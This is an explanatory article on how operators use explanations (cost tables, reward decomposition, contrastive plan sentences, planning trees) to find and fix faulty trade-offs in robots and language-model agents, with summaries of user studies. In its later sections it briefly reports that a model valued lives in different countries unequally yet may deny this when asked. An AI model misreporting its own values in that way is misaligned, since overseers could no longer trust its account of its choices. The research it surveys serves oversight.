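# Using explanations to find, override and correct an autonomous system's trade-offs

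## What the operator is asked to do

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself. Examples include a delivery robot, a program that plans routes, and a language model that uses software tools to work through a task. Most such agents serve several aims at once, and these aims conflict. The quick route, for example, is often the risky one. The agent therefore needs some way to determine how much of one aim to give up for another. When it has learned this trade-off, the result can differ from what the people around it want.

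The operator has to catch the difference. The operator watches the agent, can replace or stop its decisions (an override), and is responsible for the result. The operator's main aid is an explanation, which is any account of why the agent chose as it did, such as a chart, a comparison of two plans, a decision tree, or a written trace of reasoning. Since about 2010, researchers have been building ways for people to use explanations to find a system's mistakes and then use what they find to correct the system.

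### Turning several aims into one cost

Each aim is an objective, in the language of the field, and the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation is its policy. Minutes and collisions have no common unit, so a policy that must choose between a slow plan and a risky one needs to make one up. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

C = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … = Σ kᵢxᵢ

xᵢ is the amount of objective i that the agent expects a plan to use up or cause, and the weight kᵢ is how much each unit of it counts. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest sum C. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses this sum for a mobile robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas.

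Suppose a similar robot carries medicines to a hospital ward. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that a robot that travels independently may still need staff to load it, confirm receipt, resolve access problems or rescue a failed trip. The robot in this example has three routes to choose from, and its learned weights are 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 0.5 per passage through a patient's room.

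| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Passages through patients' rooms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 |
| B | 14 | 0.1 | 1 | 14 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 15 |
| C | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

So it takes A. (An expected 0.4 collisions means four in ten runs, on average.)

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which is easier to argue about than the weights themselves because a nurse can have a view on it without having seen the formula. This robot, for example, will accept one more collision if that saves more than five minutes, and one more trip through a patient's room if that saves more than thirty seconds.

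A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for a loss on any other, which is a limitation. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) notes that some human preferences do not fit such a sum. If the nurse thinks that no saving of time justifies driving in during an examination, she has a limit in mind, but with finite weights the sum will favor driving in once it saves enough minutes.

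A designer often sets the weights. Hayes and colleagues describe an engineer who assigns rewards and penalties, switches the agent on, watches it, and changes the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only a few of the possible settings, and they object that it leaves engineers to make a decision about values that belongs to someone else. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked self-driving researchers how they had arrived at their reward functions (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed). The researchers behind eight publications shared their process, and all of them had used some form of trial and error.

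Weights can also come from data. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes starting with a logistic regression on a dataset of human preferences, which finds the weights that best predict what people preferred.

With language-model agents, usually nobody sets the trade-off weights, and they stay implicit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) stresses that someone who delegates spending decisions to a model cannot specify her preferences in advance for every decision that will come up. The model settles the rest by whatever dispositions it has, and researchers have to infer those from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, swaps the order of the options, and counts the answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) went further and made 20 models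 perform the tasks they picked. It found stable preferences, which were stronger in more capable models, and the training objectives did not explain many of them, such as a preference for leisure. Picking tasks is quite different from trading minutes against collisions on a ward, but the results suggest that an agent has weights even when nobody has written them down.

### Wrong weights, wrong beliefs and wrong cues

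A fault is whatever inside the agent leads to the bad decisions. It can be in the weights, the predicted amounts, or the evidence the agent uses to make its predictions.

A wrong weight can make route A the wrong choice even if every figure in the robot's table is accurate. With the other weights unchanged, route B has the lowest weighted total for any collision weight between about 8.3 and 45, and route C has the lowest for anything higher. If the hospital's own collision weight lies in that range, the robot's weight of 5 is a fault.

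Errors of this sort got into print for years. Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. On a stricter test, none of the nine required driving more safely than a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, though one came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. One possible defense is that heavy collision penalties teach a learner to stay parked. Something similar happened in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018), where an agent with penalties for time and acceleration could learn to do nothing when the weight on time was too low. Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but would handle it with a better starting policy,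 or with a collision weight that rises to its true value during training.

A wrong belief is a mistake about what will happen. Suppose the robot's figure of 0.4 collisions on route A came from quiet hours, and the true figure at mealtimes, when there are trolleys everywhere, is 0.8. Then A's true cost is 16, and B is better under the weights the robot already has. Numbers like this can be an explicit part of a robot's model. The planner in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), for a robot in a health facility, includes a congestion risk between 0 and 1 for every move between locations, and an out-of-date value there would be a false belief. Beliefs can also concern how the world works. Frandzel (2022), in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, reports on an Oregon State University project in which people inspected agents that play a strategy game.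 The article's example of a bug is an agent whose predictions assume that damaged bases can sometimes be repaired, which is impossible in that game.

Hayes and colleagues give an example that separates an agent's beliefs from the weights it gives to outcomes. A household robot smashes a vase and explains that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may think that estimate is too high, or may accept it but think a slight bump to a dog matters less than a certain broken vase. Either way, the owner's complaint about the vase would sound the same. An agent with a single merged score could only report that swerving was worth, say, 3.451 less, which wouldn't show whether the owner disagrees with its estimate or its weights.

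The remaining kind of fault is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but is not the reason for it. For example, if nearly all of the robot's training runs in dim light took place at night, when corridors are empty, its network may learn to predict an empty corridor from dim light. That prediction would be wrong when a ward lowers its lights for an afternoon rest hour while visitors are still walking about. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes a for the action, u for the feature that ought to drive it and v for the shortcut. In this notation, a sound policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), which means that once the people in the corridor are in view, the lighting should make no difference to what the robot does. Frandzel's article describes a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied partly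 on a large letter "R", which was there only to mark the right side of the image.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) observes that shortcuts have long been studied in computer vision but are a fairly new subject in robotics. They are not rare in robotics, though. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), general-purpose robot policies can tie a task to a particular scene, camera set-up or trajectory when the training data are too uniform, and more data help only if they add the missing variation.

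A wrong cue usually shows up as a wrong belief, so the categories overlap. They are worth keeping apart because they need different repairs, and a wrong repair can appear to work. In the mealtime trolley example, an operator who sees the robot hit a trolley might double the collision weight to 10. The robot then calculates a penalty of 16 for route A and 15.5 for route B, so it switches to B and the mealtime collisions drop. But the weight was not the problem, and at night, when the 0.4 estimate is accurate and A is the better route, the robot now takes B as well and every delivery arrives four minutes later.

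### What common sense covers

A person can have several advantages over an agent, and they justify different responses. People tend to describe all these mistakes as the agent's lack of common sense, without distinguishing between these advantages.

Sometimes the operator has information the robot lacks. For example, the operator learns by phone that a patient has collapsed on route A and a team is treating him in the corridor. The robot has only a map and sensors, so it can't learn this until it arrives. The operator is right about route A because of what happened that afternoon, and the robot's policy may be fine on every other day.

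Another is the constraints that everyone who works in a place knows. A robot that halts in a narrow hospital corridor can block stretchers. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) addresses this problem, citing Toyota's hospital robot Potaro. Its controller has the robot move into an adjoining room, wait for the stretchers to pass and then carry on, and the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 test cases. With the weights of the running example, entering a patient's room adds 0.5 to the sum, while clearing the way for a stretcher has no effect because the sum has no term for it. The robot therefore scores better by staying where it is, unless a collision threatens.

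Other values are never written down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A worker paid per box would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she can work out the terms that law and custom imply. The robot has only the written terms of its reward, and as Knox and colleagues remark, a reward function is indifferent to any outcome it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, because designers cannot foresee everything, more foresight costs money, and current techniques cannot encode some of what people want. If they are right, better engineering will reduce the operator's work but not eliminate it.

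The operator may still be wrong. In another of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's cases, the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, so delivering them matters more than protecting the vase. People also misjudge risk and distance. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) starts from the observation that people mostly perceive both subjectively, so their ranking of paths differs from the one the robot calculates. An operator who saw the robot hit a trolley last week may feel certain that 0.4 is too low without having better data than the robot.

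### From explanation to repair

The work therefore has a definite order, at least when there is time for it.

1. Obtain an explanation. For the robot this could be the cost table, or a contrastive explanation, which sets the chosen route against another and states what each would gain and lose.
2. Look for the fault. Is a weight out of line with what the hospital wants, is a prediction false, or does a prediction rest on the wrong evidence?
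3. Test the explanation. It is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the decision, and an account can sound right without being so. If the table is faithful, raising A's expected collisions above 0.6 should send the robot to B. If the robot still takes A, something else is driving the choice.
4. Decide whether to override, bearing in mind that the agent may be the one with the better information.
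5. Feed the correction back. An override changes one delivery; the next one will go wrong in the same way unless the agent learns from it.
6. Check the repair, including on cases that were fine before, such as the night runs.

Explanatory debugging means correcting a learning system through its own explanations. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) counts it as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, started from the complaint that a user can tell a spam filter that it was wrong but not why. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, developed the idea into a set of principles and an email program. Suppose Bob writes about hockey and Alice moves his message to her sports folder.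 An ordinary learner may then classify mail from Bob as sport. In their program, Alice could see the words behind each prediction and add, remove or reweight them.

In one study, 77 people had half an hour to train a classifier to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from five examples of each. The 40 participants with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the system than the 37 who could only label messages. They also built better classifiers, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, with about a quarter as many labelled messages. This advantage depended on labels being scarce. When the researchers recomputed the results with every word in the labelled messages available to the classifier, the label-only group, which had labelled far more messages, scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

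The email classifier is very different from a robot or a language-model agent. It makes one decision at a time and doesn't have to trade time against collisions. Its explanations were also more or less guaranteed to be faithful, because the model was simple enough for the interface to show the quantities it calculates with. Even so, most participants failed to notice that the relative size of the two folders affected the predictions, although the screen showed it.

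The email users corrected their system while using it, and delays did no harm. With agents that act in the world, this work falls into two kinds. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) separate "debugging", which covers checks before deployment and investigations after something has gone wrong, from "teaming", in which people use explanations while working alongside a running agent.

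When the hospital's engineer reviews the run on route A afterwards, the outcome is already known. The engineer can spend the whole day replaying the run and trying other numbers, but it is too late to override anything, so the review can only lead to a correction. An operator supervising the run has at most ten minutes and does not yet know whether there will be a collision. She may have to stop the robot first and find out why afterwards, which puts the fourth step of the list ahead of the other five.

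Debugging and teaming also need different measures of whether an explanation is good. For debugging, Gyevnar and Towers would test whether people can predict the agent's next action, or name a change in the situation that would alter it. For teaming, they would measure how much of the task gets done and how often the person and the agent obstruct each other. They prefer both measures to asking people whether they feel they understand. They acknowledge that a team can complete its task without any explanation, so a good teaming result may not be due to the explanation.

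## Showing what an agent gives up and for what

The hospital robot's cost table explains its choice by showing where route A gains and where it loses. Learned agents rarely come with such a table. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It often learns a single number for each action, called a Q-value, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. At the start of the robot's trip, the Q-values are −14 for route A, −15 for B and −19 for C, which are the costs with the sign reversed. They show an operator that A beats B by 1, but not why.

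### One value for each objective

This loss of detail is avoidable, because the reward is a sum to begin with. A designer adds a term for time, a term for collisions and so on, and an ordinary learner receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, pass the terms to the agent separately. The agent learns one value function per objective and adds them up when it has to choose:

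Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a the action and i the objective. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method subtracts one action's value from the other's for each objective and draws each difference as a bar.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| Collisions | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Patients' rooms | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
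| Total | −14 | −15 | +1 |

Compared with A, route B costs 4 more for time and saves 1.5 on collisions and 1.5 on rooms, so A wins by 1.

Three bars are easy to read, but an agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten types of reward. For cases like that, Juozapaitis and colleagues defined a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation. It keeps the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. For the robot, time alone is enough, because its advantage of 4 is more than the total disadvantage of 3, and one disadvantage is enough to make it necessary. Collisions and rooms tie at 1.5, so the method breaks the tie by a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and keeps collisions. The operator would read that the robot accepted more collisions to save time, but would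 learn nothing about the patients' rooms, which count equally in this choice.

Readers can work out the robot's exchange rates from the bars if the physical amounts are shown next to them. Route B has 0.3 fewer expected collisions, which saves 1.5, so one collision counts as 5. It also has three fewer passages through rooms, which saves another 1.5, so each passage counts as 0.5. Since a minute counts as 1, the robot treats a collision as equivalent to five minutes and a passage through a room as equivalent to half a minute.

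This division requires the physical amounts. A collision value of −2 on route A could come from 0.4 expected collisions at a weight of 5 or from 0.8 at a weight of 2.5. An operator who sees only the bars can tell that collisions matter little to the choice, but not whether the robot's model predicts few collisions or gives each one a low weight. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep weights separate from amounts by writing the sum as Σ wᵢQᵢ, with the weight outside the learned value.

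Whether the bars are accurate depends on how the agent learns the separate values. An earlier method from 2017, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each of them on its own. After every step it moves the value for objective i towards

rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a)

where rᵢ is the reward just received for that objective, s′ is the new situation and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum amounts to an assumption that the agent will pursue objective i, and nothing else, from then on. Suppose the robot first has to choose between two lifts, and the east lift leads to routes A and B. Leaving the discount aside, the time value for the east lift would assume route A (−10), while the values for collisions and rooms would assume route B (−0.5 each). They add up to −11, and no route is that good.

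Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different target:

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total over all objectives, so every value refers to what the agent will actually do next. The three values for the east lift, −10, −2 and −2, now all describe route A. This rule provably converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. For neural networks, there are experiments but no proof. In a small grid game where the true values could be calculated, the learned values came very close to them, while those of the hybrid architecture stayed far off.

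The hybrid agent in that game stood directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its bars showed that, for every action that kept the game going, it predicted getting both the treasure and some gold. It predicted the gold because it calculated the gold value as if it would fetch the gold later. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, so the agent never took it.

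Decomposition can also expose a problem that counting an agent's successes would miss. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, agents trained with the corrected rule landed safely and consistently. But their bars near the landing pad showed that the choice of engine depended almost entirely on shaping rewards and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Shaping rewards are small bonuses that designers add to guide learning, in this case for low speed and closeness to the pad.

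### Comparing whole plans

Reward bars compare two actions at one moment, while Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans and report the differences in minutes and collisions instead of reward.

1. The designer states how to measure each objective. Collisions are a count and travel time has a standard unit, so both can go into a sentence as numbers. Intrusiveness has no unit, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot will be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".
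2. The planner finds the plan with the lowest weighted cost and calculates how much of each objective it uses up.
3. The planner picks one objective and demands an improvement on it of some minimum size. It then solves the whole problem again under that constraint, looking for the plan that does best on the other objectives. The objective under constraint keeps only a very small weight.
4. It repeats this for each of the other objectives. Where no plan can do better, the explanation states that the value is already the best possible.
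5. It puts the gains and losses of each alternative into a fixed sentence form.

The alternatives are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The operator therefore does not have to look at routes that nobody would want.

Take route A, and let the minimum improvement be 0.1 collisions or one room. No route is faster than A, so its time is already the best possible. Allowing at most 0.3 collisions leaves B and C, and B is far better on the rest. Allowing at most three rooms gives B again. The template then produces this:

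> Route B would reduce the expected number of collisions by 0.3 and take me through three fewer patients' rooms, but it would make the trip 4 minutes longer. I decided not to take it because the reduction in collisions and intrusion is not worth the longer trip.

A nurse can disagree with that without knowing any of the weights, by asking herself whether she would give four minutes for it. But the sentence only sets an upper limit on the exchange rate. If a room counts as half a minute, refusing route B implies that a collision counts as less than (4 − 1.5) / 0.3, or about 8.3 minutes.

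Route C never appears, although someone who cares a lot about collisions would want it. The planner would find it only if required to bring collisions below 0.1. If the minimum improvement is too small, the alternatives may differ so little from the plan that the user learns nothing from comparing them, and if it is too large, the planner skips the alternatives in between. Sukkerd and colleagues make the minimum a soft target that a plan may miss at a penalty. They leave its value to someone who knows the domain, and suggest that it might come from a user's own question.

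They tested the explanations on people recruited online, 99 of whom gave valid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to treat it as their own preference. They then saw three navigation plans and judged whether each was the best available under that list. Half the plans were the best available. The planner had made the rest with randomly drawn weights, so they suited preferences other than the participant's. Everyone saw the map, the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty participants also saw one to three alternatives with the explanatory sentences.

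Over the 297 judgements, the odds of a correct verdict were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion misstates this as users being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the paper's regression, the probability of a correct verdict is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is 0.75, plus 1.34 if the participant had explanations, minus 1.01 if the plan was misaligned with the participant's preference. For a participant without explanations who faces a misaligned plan, x = 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, which gives a probability of 44%.

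| Chance of a correct verdict | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fits the preference | 68% | 89% |
| Plan does not fit | 44% | 75% |

For a typical participant and a question of typical difficulty, the odds of being right on misaligned plans rise from 0.77 to 2.9, a factor of 3.8. The chance of being right rises from 44% to about 74%, a factor of 1.7.

Explanations still made a large difference on misaligned plans, which are the ones an operator needs to catch. Without explanations, people caught 44% of them, no better than guessing. With explanations, they caught 75%. Participants without explanations were no less confident about misaligned plans than about aligned ones, at about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 for both kinds of plan, even though people who had them still missed a quarter of the misaligned plans. An operator's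 confidence is therefore a poor signal of when she needs help.

It is less clear which part of the explanation produced the effect. The control group had to find better routes on the map themselves, while the other group was given them. A plain list of alternative routes might have helped as much as the sentences, but no group received one. Participants also had exact prices for everything, which a nurse does not. And they had to accept the robot's forecasts, so the result applies only to wrong weights, not to wrong beliefs.

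### What people can infer from the bars

Most studies of reward decomposition have set a harder task. Participants have to work out the agent's priorities from what they see, without being given a preference to compare with the agent's plan.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different priorities in two games. In a motorway game, one agent got most of its reward for speed, another for changing lanes, and others for keeping to the right. In Pacman, the agents favoured ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts. Participants compared two objectives at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. The analysis included 127 people for the motorway game and 159 for Pacman.

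All participants saw moments from the agent's play. Some saw moments picked by a method called HIGHLIGHTS, in which the choice of action made a big difference to the expected reward, and the others saw moments drawn at random. Some people in each group also saw reward bars for those moments. The bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall in either game. Adding it may have helped when the agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars and HIGHLIGHTS moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and random moments, but the margins of error overlap.

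Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited the bars. It did so fairly directly in Pacman, where the researchers had established each agent's true priorities by watching its play and its Q-values, which the bars also show. They also trained the agents with the hybrid reward architecture, whose separate values rest on incompatible assumptions about the future. Its bars show the values the agent adds up to choose an action, but they can be bad forecasts of the rewards it will receive.

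Pacman also shows how easily people can confuse amount with weight. The agent with equal weights on every objective concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze is full of them, even though they are worth the least apiece. Someone who sees its tall pill bars might wrongly conclude that it would give up a lot for a single pill.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), a different addition to the bars did help. The researchers made the motorway agent take its second-best action, let it follow its policy for seven more steps, and showed a video of the result beside what had actually happened. The first study had 115 participants in four groups.

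| What participants saw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Selected moments only | 31% |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Videos and bars | 64% |

The difference between the videos and the bars was not significant, but the combination clearly beat either alone. A second study, in which 49 people each used all three kinds of explanation, gave 40%, 48% and 63%. The combination probably did better because the bars show the size of a trade-off and the video shows what it means on the road. HIGHLIGHTS only changes which moments people look at, which may be why it added so little.

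People did not notice this benefit. Their confidence and satisfaction were about the same with every kind of explanation, and in the second study 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last. One called it too confusing. Even with the combination, participants got more than a third of the answers wrong.

Some evidence supports the complaint that explanations confuse people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without training in AI watch an agent play a strategy game. They gave them reward bars, heat maps of what the agent's network was sensitive to, both, or neither. Only the group with both described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But when people predicted the agent's next move, those with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best at three of the 14 decisions.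 At some of these three, the agent simply attacked the weakest enemy, and people with less to read guessed that it would.

All eight participants who spotted one error in the agent's values had seen reward bars, an advantage of the bars that the averages don't show. The agent's values included heavy penalties for harming its own side, even for attacks on enemies. It had learned these penalties while it was still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units, but it no longer made such moves.

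### Locating a fault in one component

A designer can learn more than a spectator because she can compare the forecast with what happened. On the robot's mealtime runs along route A, the predicted total penalty is 14 but the true average is 16. Only the breakdown by objective shows where the error is. Time averages 10 and rooms 2, both as predicted, but collisions average 4 instead of 2. The collision forecast is therefore wrong, and the designer has no reason to change the weights.

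MacGlashan and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, found a fault in an agent that had learned to land in Lunar Lander when they compared its predictions for each component of the reward with the rewards it received. The two matched for nearly every component, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat at the end of the episode and the true value did not. The researchers traced this to the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. All of the agent's inputs stay the same during the wait, so it could not tell how close the reward was. The researchers added an input for the time since the craft stopped moving, and the prediction improved markedly.

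They also measure how much each component influences the agent's decisions. A component can have a large bar and no influence if its reward is about the same whatever the agent does. To measure influence, they remove one component and calculate how far the preferred action would shift. In the robot example, removing either collisions or rooms leaves 12 penalty points for route A, 14.5 for B and 19 for C, so the robot would still take A. Removing time leaves 4, 1 and 0, so it would take C. Only time decides the choice, although the other two objectives make up 4 of route A's 14 points.

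Early in training, a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground stood still. This measure indicated that the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the walker made more progress early on. Knox and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for cars that learn to stay parked.

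The drawback is that the agent has to learn many predictions instead of one. A simple version of the method did worse than ordinary training across eight test environments, but after two technical corrections it did as well.

### Objectives that nobody listed

Every method so far requires the designer to name the objectives beforehand. The delivery robot's objectives don't include keeping out of a stretcher's way, so no bar will show that it is blocking one, and no contrastive sentence will mention clearing the way as an alternative. Because the bars will still add up exactly, an operator could mistake a complete account of the robot's reasons for a complete account of what is at stake.

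The components are also estimates, and MacGlashan and colleagues caution that they represent an agent's beliefs, not the truth. They apply to only one policy, so if a designer changes a weight and retrains the agent, it may behave in ways the old bars did not cover. The bars also don't show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) therefore splits the predicted reward by future time step instead of by objective, and suggests that later work could combine the two.

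Reward decomposition has still become a standard tool. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine it with other kinds of explanation. *TREX* (2026) still criticises explanation methods for typically assuming a single reward. It runs a trained policy under different user preferences, groups stretches of the resulting behaviour into clusters, and uses the clusters to explain how the agent trades one objective against another. Its tests used simulated bodies that run and swim, again with objectives the designers had specified.

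A language-model agent usually has no list of objectives to separate, so researchers have to infer its trade-offs from its choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for running an emergency department, where shorter waits require more opening hours. Each comparison is a separate request that gives the model two options, with the waiting time and cost of each. A logistic regression then predicts the model's choices from the differences between the options and the order in which they appeared.

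Applied to the robot's routes, and without the term for order, the equation would be:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(C_B − C_A)))

C is the weighted cost, so the fit yields the exchange rates. The number κ measures how strictly the agent applies them. If route A has a cost of 14 and the alternative has a cost of 15, an agent with κ = 1 would choose route A 73% of the time, and one with κ = 5 and the same exchange rates would choose it 99% of the time. An operator needs to know both the exchange rates and κ, because a robot can take the wrong corridor either by giving collisions the wrong weight or by choosing erratically.

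A model's description of its trade-offs may not match its choices, though asking for one is quicker than analysing the choices. *Utility Engineering* calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, and found that models valued them unequally. The same model may deny this if asked directly.

An agent may also have no single set of weights to find. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The estimates were of other people's preferences, not the models' own, but an operator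 can run the same check on any agent. If it treats one collision as equal to five minutes and one room as equal to half a minute, it should accept ten rooms to avoid one collision.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials of choosing between products. The models reacted to price much more strongly when the products had equal ratings. The paper interprets this as a hierarchy in which the agents compare ratings first and use price mainly when ratings don't settle the choice. Fixed weights could produce some of the same pattern, since a small difference in price will rarely outweigh a large difference in ratings. Correcting the trade-off would mean adjusting those weights if the agent uses them, or changing the rule that puts ratings first if it follows a hierarchy.

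Like reward bars, weights inferred from choices cover only the factors that researchers thought to include. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) takes its list of values from a psychological model of polite speech and can find trade-offs only among those values. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the researchers could measure the effect of a product's position on the page because they had included it in their equation for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position strongly influenced what the agents bought, even among identical products, and each model favoured different positions, though no shopper had asked for that.

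## Finding false beliefs in a record of decisions

Reward bars and contrastive sentences explain one decision or one plan at a time, so a reviewer has to choose which ones to look at. A robot that makes thirty ten-minute deliveries a day and picks a movement every second makes 18,000 choices a day, and a reviewer can study perhaps a dozen. A random dozen may well miss a false belief that matters only at mealtimes.

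### Choosing which decisions to read

The obvious place to look for false beliefs is in the runs that went badly. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) collected 13 games that a strategy-game agent had lost, expecting that errors in its reasoning had contributed to the defeats. The early decisions in those games were not worth reading, because a strong agent can recover from a bad opening and its estimated chance of winning was about the same whatever it did. It was more useful to read the decisions just before the estimate suddenly fell and those where it varied a lot between the available actions.

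A sudden fall means that events have contradicted the agent's forecast. A single fall could be bad luck, but repeated falls in the same kind of situation suggest that the agent believes something false about it, because rises and falls cancel out on average if the forecasts are accurate.

Lam and colleagues chose their decisions by hand. To automate the choice, they point to a measure of how critical a situation is:

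criticality(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a)

A situation's criticality is the value of the best action minus the average value of all the available actions. At the start of the delivery robot's trip, the actions have values of −14, −15 and −19, which average −16, so the criticality is 2. When every action is equally good, the criticality is 0. HIGHLIGHTS, the method used to pick moments of play for the motorway and Pacman studies, is based on a similar idea.

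Such measures can miss false beliefs because they rely on the agent's own values. A robot that wrongly expects 0.4 collisions on route A at mealtimes will calculate a criticality of 2 at both noon and midnight, so a reviewer using the measure has no reason to examine the noon decision. Selecting runs with bad outcomes avoids this problem but misses any false belief that happened to do no harm, so a sensible sample also includes some ordinary runs.

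### Checking a plan one step at a time

Lam and colleagues used a two-player tug-of-war game built with the StarCraft 2 engine. There are two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, a player can buy buildings in one lane, and these produce soldiers that march towards the enemy. The first player to destroy a base wins. If nobody has done so after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

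The agent looks ahead before each purchase, using three things it has learned: a ranking of actions, a transition model T that predicts the next state of the game, and a value function V that estimates the chance of winning from a state.

1. It ranks its possible actions and keeps the best 20, and keeps the opponent's best 10 replies to each.
2. For each of the 200 combinations, T predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later.
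3. From each predicted state it repeats the process with five of its own actions and three replies, which gives 3,000 predicted states one minute ahead.
4. V estimates the chance of winning from each of these.
5. Working backwards, the agent assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most, and takes the action that leaves it best off.

If the system looked only one round ahead, it would choose the action a that maximises min_b V(T(s, a, b)), where b is the opponent's reply. One wrong prediction from T can therefore make the value computed by V wrong and change which action the system chooses.

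This tree of predictions is the agent's actual calculation, so it is a faithful explanation. Because the tree is far too big to read, the interface first shows only the path the agent calculates to be best play for both sides, and users expand other branches as they need them.

Three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent used it. In about four hours they found several predictions that break the rules of the game. In one, a base is almost destroyed at round 39 but has more health at round 40, the kind of impossible repair that Frandzel's article mentions. In another, the opponent has two units of a type for which it owns no building. In a third, the number of soldiers in one lane depends on what the players buy in the other. The agent also kept planning past a state in which it had already lost, and gave itself some chance of winning from there.

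A reviewer can see these errors without understanding the whole decision or knowing what the agent should have bought. To see that a base has regained health, the reviewer only needs to compare two neighbouring boxes and know one rule. A reviewer who tried to judge the agent's purchases would often be wrong, because the agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game.

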